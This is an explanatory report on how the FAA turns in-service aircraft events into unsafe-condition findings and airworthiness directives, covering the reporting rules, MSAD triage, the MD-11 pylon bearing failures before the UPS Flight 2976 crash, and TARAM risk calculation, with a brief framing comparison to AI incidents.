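# How the FAA Turns Field Events into Findings of an Unsafe Condition, and What an AI Equivalent Would Need

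## What an unsafe condition is in aviation law

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. It can require everyone who operates a type of aircraft to inspect, repair or modify it, or to fly it within new limits. The FAA may issue a directive only after finding an "unsafe condition" in the product. Through this finding, an event on one aircraft, such as a cracked bracket or a control surface that moved without command, leads to a duty for every operator of the type. For large airplanes, the FAA supports the finding by calculating expected deaths with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Developers and regulators of AI systems face a similar problem when a released system causes an incident, because they have to decide what one event shows about all the other copies in use.

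### Certification as a prediction

Before an airline can fly a new model, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The company and the FAA settle which rules apply, and the company then shows through analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests that the design meets each of them. For transport category airplanes, the class that airlines and business jet operators fly, most of these rules are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Production requires a separate approval, and each finished airplane gets its own airworthiness certificate if it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. After approval, the company that holds the type certificate still has obligations to the FAA, including reporting certain failures.

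Flight testing runs to some thousands of hours, far too few to reveal rare failures. Section 25.1309 partly makes up for this by requiring analysis. The manufacturer lists the ways the airplane's systems can fail, sorts these "failure conditions" by effect, and estimates how often each will occur. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule in force since 26 September 2024, revised the section to make the criteria uniform across systems, including flight controls and powerplants.

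In the regulation "extremely improbable" is a matter of words: nobody expects the failure in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. The familiar number, about one in a billion per flight hour, comes from the FAA's guidance on compliance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. Its derivation is rough. Engineers started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures of systems. They then assumed that an airplane has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

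10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

No fleet can confirm a figure that small. An invented but realistic fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million flight hours. A failure condition exactly at the target rate would have an expected count of 0.09 over those hours, so it would never occur in most such fleets. Zero events in 90 million hours would exclude, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3.3 per hundred million hours, some 33 times the target. If the airplane had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the target rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures before the fleet retired would be nine.

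One early event carries more information than years of silence. In the first year this fleet flies 3 million hours, and a given failure condition at the target rate has about a 0.3 percent chance of occurring in that time. If it does occur, the engineers have good reason to suspect their estimate. (The suspicion should be milder for someone who was watching all hundred conditions at once, because the chance of at least one event among them is about 26 percent.)

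Such an estimate can go wrong because analysts have to make assumptions about how often parts fail, whether failures are independent, and how fast pilots will recognize a fault and respond to it. The FAA treats these assumptions as open to correction. Its internal order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) requires engineers who study an in-service problem to pass what they learn about flight controls and pilot responses back to the certification staff. Other problems never appeared in the design analysis. At Congress's request, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the FAA's method. *Overview of TARAM* (2022), a chapter of that review, lists events that can start a risk calculation, including accidents, incidents, defective components that passed a factory's quality control, and anomalies that mechanics discover during maintenance. The chapter also notes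 that no aircraft in service is absolutely safe.

So the FAA keeps monitoring a type after certifying it, which it calls continued operational safety. Its engineers collect reports, screen them for hazards, calculate the risk of those that look serious, take the results to a review board, look for causes and choose a remedy. The order just named sets out these steps as Monitor Safety/Analyze Data, or MSAD. For transport airplanes, engineers use TARAM to calculate the risk.

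### The two findings in section 39.5

Under 14 CFR 39.5, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. "Product" means an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Anyone who operates a product that does not meet the directive breaks the law.

The second finding extends the concern from one airplane to the rest of the fleet. If a mechanic drops a wrench into a wing and it jams a cable, that airplane is dangerous, but the event gives little reason to fear for the others. If a bracket is made of the wrong alloy and the supplier shipped a whole batch, the flaw probably already exists in other airplanes. A fatigue crack may not exist in any other airplane yet, but may still be likely to develop as others reach the same age. The phrase "exist or develop" covers both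 the batch and the crack.

The regulation sets no probability at which a condition becomes "likely" to exist elsewhere, and no number of deaths or rate per flight hour at which it becomes "unsafe". Only the FAA's internal guidance gives numbers, as guideline values that engineers compare with the risk they calculate.

The FAA has avoided making those values the definition of an unsafe condition. In its 2025 draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the agency describes the risk calculation as one of several factors in a decision and says the policy does not by itself determine an unsafe condition or restrict the agency's authority to find one. The National Academies understood the existing practice the same way. If engineers judge a hazard urgent, the FAA can issue a directive before anyone has run TARAM, but the 2023 order requires the risk analysis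 to follow.

The FAA also leaves room for judgment about nonfatal injuries. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the draft manual attached to the 2025 policy, describes a method that counts fatalities, but it accepts that a condition may be unacceptable because it would routinely injure people without killing them. The FAA considers such injuries too varied for a general guideline, so the manager of the responsible certification branch decides case by case whether the risk justifies corrective action.

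A good argument for leaving "unsafe condition" undefined is that a new kind of failure comes with almost no data, so a regulator that had to prove a failure rate before acting would often have to wait for a second accident. But without a common standard, two engineers with the same facts can reach different conclusions, and a manufacturer cannot easily predict either one. The FAA has responded by standardizing the analysis and leaving the legal finding open. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes the quality of the analysis very important.

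### EASA's written definition

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further and defined an unsafe condition in its guidance to point 21.A.3B of Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft and their parts. The definition requires factual evidence, from service experience, analysis or tests, of at least one of three things. The most important is that an event may occur that would kill people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, or would badly reduce safety margins, overload the crew so that they could not be relied on to do their tasks, or seriously injure an occupant. This criterion does not apply if the event's probability is shown to be within the limit in the applicable certification specifications. The other two are an unacceptable risk of serious or fatal injury to people outside the aircraft, and a failure of equipment for surviving accidents to do its job.

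EASA's definition also gives no number, but it implies one. For a catastrophic event in a large airplane's systems, the European certification limit is also on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. EASA is explicit about the burden of proof as well. Once the evidence shows that a fatal event may occur, the condition counts as unsafe until someone shows that the event is rare enough.

The FAA separates the certification and in-service standards more than EASA does. In the draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers not to use TARAM to validate or invalidate an earlier part 25 certification. Suppose service data indicate a catastrophic failure rate of one per hundred million flight hours, ten times the certification figure. Under EASA's wording, the exception would no longer apply and the condition would be unsafe. An FAA engineer would still have to calculate the resulting risk to the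 affected fleet and to a person aboard, then compare both with guidelines for in-service airplanes.

Both agencies leave room for judgment, though EASA gives a definition to start from. Under EASA's guidance too, a design can meet every specification and still have an unsafe condition. Non-compliance generally counts as unsafe, but the company can rebut that by showing that the possible consequences fall outside the definition. EASA also reserves the right to issue a directive in cases the definition does not cover.

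### Who must act: the state of design

Under Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation and bilateral agreements between authorities, the main responsibility for an airplane type's safety in service rests with the "state of design", the authority with jurisdiction over the organization responsible for the design. That is the FAA for Boeing airplanes and EASA for Airbus airplanes. Because airplanes cross borders, the two agencies would duplicate each other's work if each investigated every type.

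When the state of design finds an unsafe condition, it sends other countries mandatory continuing airworthiness information, usually its own directive. That document does not bind American operators, so the FAA makes its own finding under part 39 and issues its own rule. In December 2025, for example, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* replaced an earlier directive on the modules that control the Airbus A350's elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The earlier directive had required operators to replace affected modules and had restricted which modules they could install in which position. Airbus had since developed a modification that, in the FAA's words, "eliminates the unsafe condition". This wording fits the legal meaning of an unsafe condition as a property of a product that an engineering change can remove.

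The FAA may also disagree with the state of design. It can require a substantially different repair, set a different deadline or decline to act. The draft handbook directs engineers to TARAM when the FAA is considering any of these options, and the FAA expects a calculation to help the two authorities resolve their disagreement.

### The documents and their current status

Before 2011, the FAA had little written method for this. Advisory Circular 39-8 covered engines and auxiliary power units, and still does. For the rest of a transport airplane, the FAA says its staff relied on engineering judgment and, to a lesser extent, on figures derived "very loosely" from the certification guidance for section 25.1309.

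The change began with the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (Order 8110.107), dated 12 March 2010 and effective 15 September. The order directed engineers for every product type to express risk in units convertible to fatal accidents, and to record both the total risk to the fleet and the risk to an individual. It left the method of calculation to the offices responsible for each product type. The method for transport airplanes followed on 4 November 2011, when the FAA issued policy statement PS-ANM-25-05 and the first TARAM Handbook. The FAA issued a revised order, 8110.107A, in October 2012.

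After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act required a study by the National Academies. It also required the FAA to notify Congress of TARAM findings after a fatal transport airplane accident if a directive to correct the design was likely. In the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the National Academies committee found that FAA offices had come to use different methods. The Seattle certification office had issued its own safety manual in September 2021, with its own spreadsheets and a variant of the method called TARA, while other offices used the worksheets in the 2011 handbook. The committee could not see how one office could approve guidance for "transport airplanes" in general without agreement from the others or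 from higher authority. It recommended that the FAA update its policy on both TARAM and MSAD within 18 months.

Order 8110.107B followed on 13 October 2023. The FAA has since amended it with Change 1, whose published text leaves the effective date blank. The amendment changed the membership of the review board, added instructions on uncertainty in risk calculations and on aircraft with unusual missions such as firefighting, and removed references to a retired software tool.

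The FAA has been slower to revise the handbook. In March 2025 it published a revised policy, PS-AIR-25-05-R1, and a revised TARAM Handbook for public comment. The drafts would cancel both 2011 documents. In *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, the aviation lawyer Jason Dickstein asked members of MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts, to send him their views by 18 April.

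There is no public confirmation that the FAA has adopted the revised policy and handbook. The published policy still has "DRAFT" where the date should be, and the handbook has the placeholder "Issued on [date here]". The FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, last updated on 28 September 2026, lists no open drafts. That is consistent with the comment period having ended, but it doesn't show whether the FAA adopted the drafts, because the agency posts final policies in a separate database, the Dynamic Regulatory System. On this evidence, the revised handbook is best treated as a proposal, and the 2011 policy and handbook as the last versions known to be final.

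Order 8110.107B is in force whatever happens to the drafts. It requires engineers to calculate fleet risk, individual risk and the time available for a fix, and it prevails wherever the handbook conflicts with it. The details of those calculations can change. When the National Academies described the practice in 2022, engineers calculating the total risk to an uncorrected fleet measured an accident's severity by the share of people aboard who would die. Under the draft handbook, they would count deaths when an accident exposes 150 or more people and keep using the share when it exposes fewer.

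## How field reports reach the FAA and are screened

FAA engineers can calculate the risk of a problem only after someone has noticed it, thought it worth reporting, and described it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Most of this happens outside the FAA, in airline hangars, repair shops and manufacturers' engineering offices. Several rules set out who must report, but they leave much to the reporting company's judgment.

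### Who has to report, and how soon

Under 14 CFR 21.3, a design approval holder (usually the manufacturer) must tell the FAA when it determines that a failure, malfunction or defect has caused an occurrence on a fixed list. The list includes fires started by faulty equipment, engine failures, and significant defects in an aircraft's primary structure from causes such as fatigue or corrosion. The company must also report a defect that got past its quality system if the defect could lead to one of these occurrences. The report is due within 24 hours after the company determines that a reportable failure has occurred, which may be long after the event. The company need not report failures that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, or those that it knows someone else has reported to the FAA. An event can therefore go unreported because nobody told the manufacturer, because its engineers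 are still studying it, or because they have concluded that it doesn't belong on the list.

Airlines have a similar duty under 14 CFR 121.703. They must send the FAA a "service difficulty report" on each listed failure, such as a fire or engine shutdown in flight, or a structural crack beyond the manufacturer's or the FAA's accepted limits. They must also report any other failure that, in their opinion, has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. The reports for each 24-hour period are due within the next 96 hours, even if some details are missing. Repair stations have 96 hours to report a serious defect in a part they work on. Section 121.703 does not require airlines to tell the manufacturer anything, so the FAA and the manufacturer can have records of different events.

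The FAA's predecessor once required operators to report any defect that "endangered, or could have endangered" safe operation, according to *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), the FAA order that governs these reports. Operators complained that this was too ambiguous, so the agency added a list of specific events but kept the general wording. Both remain in today's rules. The order cites phrases such as "when it determines" and "in their opinion" as signs that the reporter must make a decision about risk, so in effect the reporter screens the event before the FAA does.

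Accidents are documented much more fully. Under 49 CFR part 830, an operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a malfunction of the flight controls. The operator must also file a written report on an accident within ten days. Few serious airliner accidents go unnoticed, but they are rare, and an engineer who relied on them would learn about a defect only after it had caused one. Accident records also contain little information about how often the same part broke without causing an accident.

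Voluntary reports fill some of these gaps. Private owners can send the FAA a malfunction or defect report. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before it releases a report. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. A pilot's account may explain why a crew misread a warning, which a form about a broken part rarely does. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a problem is at best a lower bound on the number of events.

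An FAA manager, Brian Knaup, testified in May 2026 that Boeing alone submits about 4,000 reports a year under its continued operational safety program, which it formally agreed with the FAA in 2005. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), he said that about half of the reports count as potential safety issues and that between 50 and 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives. That is one directive for every 40 to 80 reports, so the process depends on someone correctly setting most of them aside.

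Data quality makes this harder. The FAA canceled its old order on service difficulty reports in 2011 and did not replace it until March 2024. In the new order, the agency concedes that the processing and analysis of reports had become inconsistent in the meantime, partly because a reorganization had eliminated the regional offices that did some of the work. Staff had kept collecting reports largely out of habit. According to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*, witnesses at a 2026 NTSB hearing said that people filing reports give the same part different names and codes, so a search for earlier failures can miss them. FAA witnesses also said that sparse reports limit what a trend analysis can show.

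### The first three steps of MSAD

In the first step of Monitor Safety/Analyze Data, engineers gather reports from these sources and from the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA order requires the certification staff to share product risks with the office that looks for hazards in airlines' maintenance programs, and to review what that office sends back. If an event involves several FAA branches, the review is not complete until each has finished its part. Sometimes two offices each have to fix something, for example when a manufacturing error exposes a weakness in a design.

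The second step is a preliminary risk assessment, which amounts to triage. Under the order, a group should preferably do it rather than a single engineer, so that one person's mistake does not decide the outcome. A group must include a senior engineer from the most affected discipline. The engineers work through eight questions.

| Question | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|
| Does an urgent unsafe condition need immediate action? | Assign an engineer at once, convene an emergency review board and brief management; analyze the risk after the urgent action. |
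| Could the hazard involve sensitive security information? | Contact the FAA's security staff, who may move the case out of MSAD. |
| Could someone have interfered electronically with the aircraft's systems? | Contact a cybersecurity specialist, who may also move the case. |
| Could the problem affect the wider aviation system and need an agency-wide investigation? | Have the hazard entered in the FAA's agency-wide tracking system and start an assessment there. |
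| Does a design-related hazard extend across different products? | Identify it and coordinate with the Fleet Safety Section and the other branches affected. |
| Does an existing airworthiness directive already deal with the hazard adequately? | Link the new report to that directive. |
| Is this a potential hazard that needs more investigation? | Assign an engineer to investigate and analyze the risk. |
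| Is the risk negligible? | Record that judgment and keep the event for trending, but take it no further for now. |

The answer to more than one question can be yes. For example, a cracked part might need urgent action on one airplane type and also turn up on another. Engineers may return to the questions when they learn more. The question about negligible risk deserves the most care, because if the answer is yes, nobody calculates the risk. The table gives no numerical threshold for "negligible." As a safeguard, the FAA keeps a record of the event and can reopen it if new information suggests a higher risk, but this requires someone to connect the next report with the old one and doubt the original reasoning.

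The third step is for urgent cases. The engineer does whatever analysis time allows and briefs management or a corrective action review board, the FAA board that decides whether a safety issue exists and what to require. If told to, the engineer starts an emergency directive or another rule that takes effect without prior public comment, and does the full analysis of risk and causes afterwards. This step also includes the duty to notify Congress of TARAM findings. The duty covers transport airplanes certified for 30 or more passengers and their cargo versions, so a crash with no passengers aboard can qualify.

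### The MD-11 bearing failures before the crash

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, a Boeing MD-11F cargo jet, lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Before the crash, mechanics had found broken bearings in the same kind of engine mount on other airplanes, and engineers had judged the breaks harmless.

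Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. The back of the pylon has two lugs, metal fittings with a hole through each, and a spherical bearing sits in the holes. The bearing is a ball inside a steel collar called the race. A bolt through the ball attaches the lugs to the wing. The original race had a grease groove around its inner surface and could crack there. A crack that went all the way around split the race into two rings, which could slide out of the lugs in opposite directions.

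The first known report dates from 2002, five years after Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's designer. An operator told Boeing that a bearing race had broken in half and the forward lug had bent. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no evidence that Boeing reviewed the event under its continued operational safety process, in which an internal board considers an event and Boeing reports it to the FAA. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the event, so its witnesses could not explain the decision.

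In August 2007 FedEx filed a service difficulty report on another fractured race. Boeing approved replacing that bearing as a major repair, but there is no evidence that it knew the old one had broken. A month later a repair company working on a different operator's MD-11 found a fractured race and a cracked lug. The airplane had flown only 6,058 cycles, each one a takeoff and a landing.

This time Boeing's internal safety board reviewed the event. It told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue" because a bearing failure would not make the lug joint fail. The board argued that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, that the second lug would hold if the first one failed, and that mechanics would see the damage during visual inspections, which took place every 30 months and alternated between general and detailed. In terms of a risk calculation, Boeing had set the probability that a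 broken bearing would lead to the loss of an engine close to zero.

The argument about the second lug held only if whatever broke the first left the second in good condition. But a broken race changes how the lugs share the load, and several earlier incidents had shown that this could crack or deform a lug. The same bearing failure could therefore weaken both. In Louisville, both lugs had fatigue cracks and both fractured.

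It is still unclear exactly what the FAA knew in 2007. Boeing's explanation referred to an analysis of lug cracks, which a reader might have taken for a hypothetical check. Melanie Violette, a technical advisor at the FAA, testified that information about an actual crack in the lug had not reached the safety program, and that the determination "might very well have been different" if it had. On her account, the FAA could not challenge the reasoning because the most important observation was missing from the file.

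Boeing designed a new bearing without the groove, and in May 2008 it recommended the part to operators in a service letter, a type of document usually used for routine information. The letter described one failure, did not mention the cracked lug, and called the existing inspections sufficient. Within nine months Boeing received three more reports of bearing trouble. One, from UPS, went to the safety board as an extension of the 2007 case, and another involved a deformed lug.

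NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, describes the updated service letter of 7 February 2011, which became famous after the crash. The letter described four race failures on three airplanes, all of which had started at the groove, and gave Boeing's conclusion that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Boeing had added a check for races sticking out of the lugs to the maintenance manual. The letter recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with the new design but did not prohibit operators from installing the old one again. It did not mention damage to the lugs. UPS reviewed both letters and decided that it did not need to act.

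According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, said that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had called such bearing failures a safety-of-flight condition. If he is right, the manufacturer came to see the hazard as less serious over three decades.

The parties now disagree about the inspections. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) describes their submissions to the NTSB. UPS says that it relied on Boeing's statement that the failures did not threaten flight safety, and that Boeing never moved the improved check from the manual into the FAA-approved maintenance schedule. ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the company that last inspected the mount, says UPS asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not bearing failure. Both companies also note that Boeing had called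 the existing inspection requirements sufficient while saying that changes to them were warranted. An airline engineer could easily read a letter containing both statements and take no action.

Another opportunity came in 2014, when Boeing asked the FAA to delay some structural inspections of the MD-11, including the first advanced inspection of the lugs. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from certification, and the FAA agreed to move the threshold from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. By then, Boeing had received at least five reports of bearing trouble. AVweb's *Guest Post: A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists failures between 2002 and 2009 at 6,058 to 13,650 cycles, all well below the original threshold. The accident airplane had flown about 21,000 cycles, which was past the old threshold but well short of the new one. It is unknown whether an inspection at 19,900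 cycles would have found anything.

An FAA witness told the NTSB that the agency relies on the applicant for the data behind such requests. But the FAA had received some failure reports itself, so it could in principle have checked the calculation against them.

### How much the reporting system missed

The NTSB found ten bearing failures that preceded the one in Louisville. Operators or repairers had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Two of these were reported to both, and one failure, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022, was reported to neither. Boeing had considered two of the ten failures in its safety process.

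These figures concern one part on one type, so they can't be turned into a general rate of underreporting. They do allow a rough estimate of how many failures remained unknown even to the NTSB. Of the four cases reported to the FAA, Boeing also knew of two, which suggests that Boeing heard of about half of all cases. If its seven reports were half of the total, there were about 14:

7 × 4 ÷ 2 = 14

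The estimate assumes that reporting an event to Boeing did not change the chance of reporting it to the FAA. That may be wrong in either direction, since a diligent airline might tell both and a busy one might think that telling either was enough. The estimate also depends on very few cases. With three shared cases instead of two, it would be about nine, which is fewer than the NTSB found.

A bigger gap is that no rule can make operators report failures they haven't noticed. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found fractured races on three. AVweb reports that inspectors also found one on a DC-10, the older airplane from which McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11. Nobody had noticed these failures before. UPS's program called for visual inspections of the mount every 72 months, and the accident airplane had last had them in 2021. Mechanics had lubricated the same mount in October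 2025, weeks before the crash.

Section 21.3 covers significant defects in primary structure. During certification, analysts had classified the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could be catastrophic. A company that believed a broken bearing could not harm the lugs therefore had a reason to treat the break as a maintenance matter and not report it, which reduced the evidence that might have corrected that belief. At the hearing in May 2026, an FAA witness said that the bearing should count as a principal structural element because its failure could weaken the lugs, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*. Boeing's Scott Hirsch testified that the earlier events would be reportable under the company's program today.

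Not all of this was a failure of MSAD, since Boeing made the decisive judgment in 2007, three years before the FAA's first MSAD order took effect. But the current order encourages voluntary agreements under which a manufacturer carries out many of the MSAD steps with its own methods while FAA engineers oversee the work. The company could still answer the question about negligible risk wrongly, and the FAA would see the case only as the company described it.

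Keeping old events for trending is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the MD-11 shows how this can fail. When Boeing added the UPS event to the 2007 case, it applied the old conclusion to the new failure. Aviation Week reports that the agreement in force at the time allowed this, while under the current process similar events would produce several cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review. That seems a real improvement, since even someone who accepts the engineering argument can see the count growing. But it would not have helped with the FedEx failure of 2022, which neither Boeing nor the FAA heard about. Boeing could also have looked up other failures. Air Data News reports that the FAA's service difficulty reports had documented several failures of the component, and that the NTSB questioned Boeing over its use of them. "We had something here, we just didn't do anything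 about it," said John DeLeeuw, a member of the board.

### The emergency directive and the findings of 2026

The FAA acted within four days of the crash. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025), issued on 8 November, prohibited further flight by any MD-11 until its operator had inspected it and corrected any problems by a method the FAA approved. Although the cause of the engine's separation was still under investigation, the FAA found in the directive that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same design. Losing an engine during takeoff is a serious hazard, and while the structural failure remained unexplained, there was little reason to think that other airplanes of that design were free of the problem.

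Later that month, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) replaced the first directive and extended the grounding to the MD-10 and several versions of the DC-10. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* attributes the change to the similar structure of the planes' engine pylons. Whether a hazard extends across products is one of the table's questions. The FAA judged that this one did, and the broken race on a DC-10 later supported that judgment.

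In January 2026 the NTSB reported that its laboratory had found fatigue cracks that started around the whole circumference of the race, at the edge of the groove. The cracks covered about 75 percent of the fracture surface, and the rest had broken from overload. The hearing in May added the history of earlier failures, and officials from both Boeing and the FAA admitted there that they had misunderstood what a broken bearing could do to the lugs.

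Shortly before the hearing, the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Airlines have to install new spherical bearings and inspect the mounts more often. UPS had already retired its fleet. FedEx resumed flights in May and intends to retire its MD-11s by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

The physical sequence from cracked race to broken lugs now seems well established, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when the parties' submissions became public in July 2026. It expected to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027. In January its investigators were still reviewing how Boeing's advice had entered the maintenance documents, how UPS had applied it, and what Boeing and the FAA had written to each other before and after the 2011 letter. They were also studying why the airplane,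 which reached only about 30 feet, could not climb on its remaining engines. Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all contributed to the accident, and that the NTSB must now decide how much responsibility each bears.

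## How the expected harm is calculated

In a TARAM calculation, Boeing's 2007 judgment about the MD-11 bearing would be one number, the chance that a known defect leads to an accident, which an engineer would have to record on a worksheet and justify. The engineer multiplies this chance by how often the defect occurs, how much the affected airplanes will fly, and the share of people aboard who usually die in such an accident. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in finding the inputs. Two worked examples in the FAA's draft handbook show how much the result can depend on a single guess, though both contain mistakes.

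### The factors

The engineer starts from the condition under study, which is the failure, defect or event whose risk needs a number. From there the engineer works towards an unsafe outcome, such as an uncontrolled crash, for which the FAA knows or can estimate how deadly it usually is. For a part that is as likely to fail when new as when old, the FAA gives this formula:

fleet risk = frequency × utilization × number of airplanes × time × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

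Frequency is the rate at which the condition occurs, usually per flight hour. Utilization is the number of hours an average airplane flies in a day. Multiplying utilization by the number of airplanes and the number of days gives the exposure, and multiplying that by the frequency gives the expected number of occurrences. The conditional probability is the share of occurrences that end in the unsafe outcome, and the fatal injury ratio is the share of exposed people who die when that outcome happens. The result is in weighted events, which the engineer multiplies by the number of exposed occupants to get deaths.

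Individual risk uses only three of these factors:

individual risk = frequency × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

The calculation of individual risk leaves out fleet size and time because a passenger is in no more danger if 500 other airplanes have the same part. If ten old airplanes with a serious defect have a year left to fly, the fleet risk may be tiny even though the risk to each passenger is unacceptable.

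The uncorrected fleet risk is the risk if the FAA requires nothing. The engineer usually calculates it over the time until the affected airplanes retire. The engineer can multiply the total time by the average number of airplanes flying during it, or the total number of airplanes by the average time each will fly. Multiplying the two totals would count hours before some airplanes are delivered and after others retire. Without better information, the FAA assumes that an airplane retires after 35 years. The calculation also includes airplanes not yet built, unless the manufacturer plans to correct the flaw in production.

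The FAA derives the fatal injury ratio from past events of the same kind, including those that everyone survived, by dividing the number of deaths by the number of people aboard. Many runway overruns kill nobody, for example, so the ratio for an overrun is well below the death rate in fatal overruns. The deaths include people killed on the ground, but only people aboard are counted as exposed. As the National Academies pointed out, the ratio can therefore exceed one, and then it isn't a probability. The crash of UPS Flight 2976 killed 15 people with three aboard, which gives a ratio of five. The handbook also doesn't make clear whether the FAA pools all past events or averages their separate ratios. If the only events on record were the UPS crash and one that all 197 people aboard survived, pooling would give 15 ÷ 200 = 0.075 and averaging would give 2.5.

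The FAA counts the airplane's full capacity, including crew, as exposed occupants because data on how full the flights are is hard to get and changes over time. Some hazards threaten only the people in a few seats. If a failure would kill one person on an airplane that carries 100, the engineer calculates fleet risk with one exposed occupant and a ratio of 1.0, and individual risk with a ratio of 0.01. Other defects cause deaths only by making an accident worse. For a jammed emergency exit, the engineer counts only the additional deaths it would cause, because some people would die in a burning cabin even if every exit opened.

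### How often the condition occurs

The simplest estimate of frequency is the number of known occurrences divided by the hours the fleet has flown. If there have been no occurrences, this gives zero, which is almost certainly too low for a defect that someone has found, say in a laboratory test. In that case, the FAA suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown.

The number is the natural logarithm of 2. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which is one half when λT = 0.693. The rule therefore selects the rate at which a clean record was exactly as likely as not. A fleet with 8.64 million hours and no failures would get

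0.693 ÷ 8,640,000 = 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The estimate shrinks slowly as the hours accumulate. Even after 90 million hours without the failure, the estimated rate would be 7.7 per billion hours, nearly eight times the certification figure for a catastrophic failure. The FAA allows such methods only when the engineer wants a best estimate of the true rate. It therefore seems sensible to use the rule only for defects with some physical evidence. Otherwise an engineer could use it to assign a substantial risk to any imaginable failure.

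Some failures stay hidden for many flights, and each of those flights carries the risk. The engineer allows for this with an effective frequency:

effective frequency ≈ frequency × (1 + average hidden time ÷ length of a flight)

Suppose mechanics test a valve every 1,000 hours and flights last two hours. A failed valve stays in place for 500 hours on average, or 250 flights after the one on which it failed, so its effective frequency is 251 times its failure rate. Airlines may also fly for a limited time with certain items known to be broken, under an approved document called the minimum equipment list. For these items, the engineer multiplies the extra time by the chance that the airline will postpone the repair. A design flaw present in every airplane has no rate of occurrence, so the engineer uses the frequency of another event in the chain that leads to the accident.

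### From the condition to the accident

The conditional probability usually covers several steps. The engineer writes a causal chain listing everything that has to happen between the condition and the unsafe outcome, estimates the probability of each step, and multiplies the probabilities together. The chain has to end in an actual event, such as a crash or an overrun. The FAA does not accept certification categories such as "catastrophic" or intermediate states that might lead to an accident as end points.

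If several events in the chain have a known fatal injury ratio, the engineer should use the ratio for the event closest to the condition. The FAA's example is a broken landing gear strut. A strut failure may make the gear collapse, after which the airplane may run off the runway or catch fire, and the passengers may have to evacuate. The ratio for a gear collapse already reflects these later events, because past collapses include the ones that led to fires and the ones that didn't. The engineer needs only the chance that a broken strut makes the gear collapse.

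An engineer who also multiplied by the chance of a fire would count that chance twice and underestimate the risk. If one collapse in ten led to a fire, the result would be too low by a factor of ten. The same error can occur at the start of the chain, for instance when the frequency already covers only failures in icing conditions and the engineer multiplies it by the probability of ice.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong result when an engineer treats connected failures as independent. The National Academies noted that one failure most often makes the next more likely, so ignoring the connection can understate the risk. Suppose each of the two lugs in the MD-11's engine mount had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking in some period. The chance of both breaking would be one in a million if the breaks were independent, but it could be close to one in a thousand if the first break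 overloaded the second lug.

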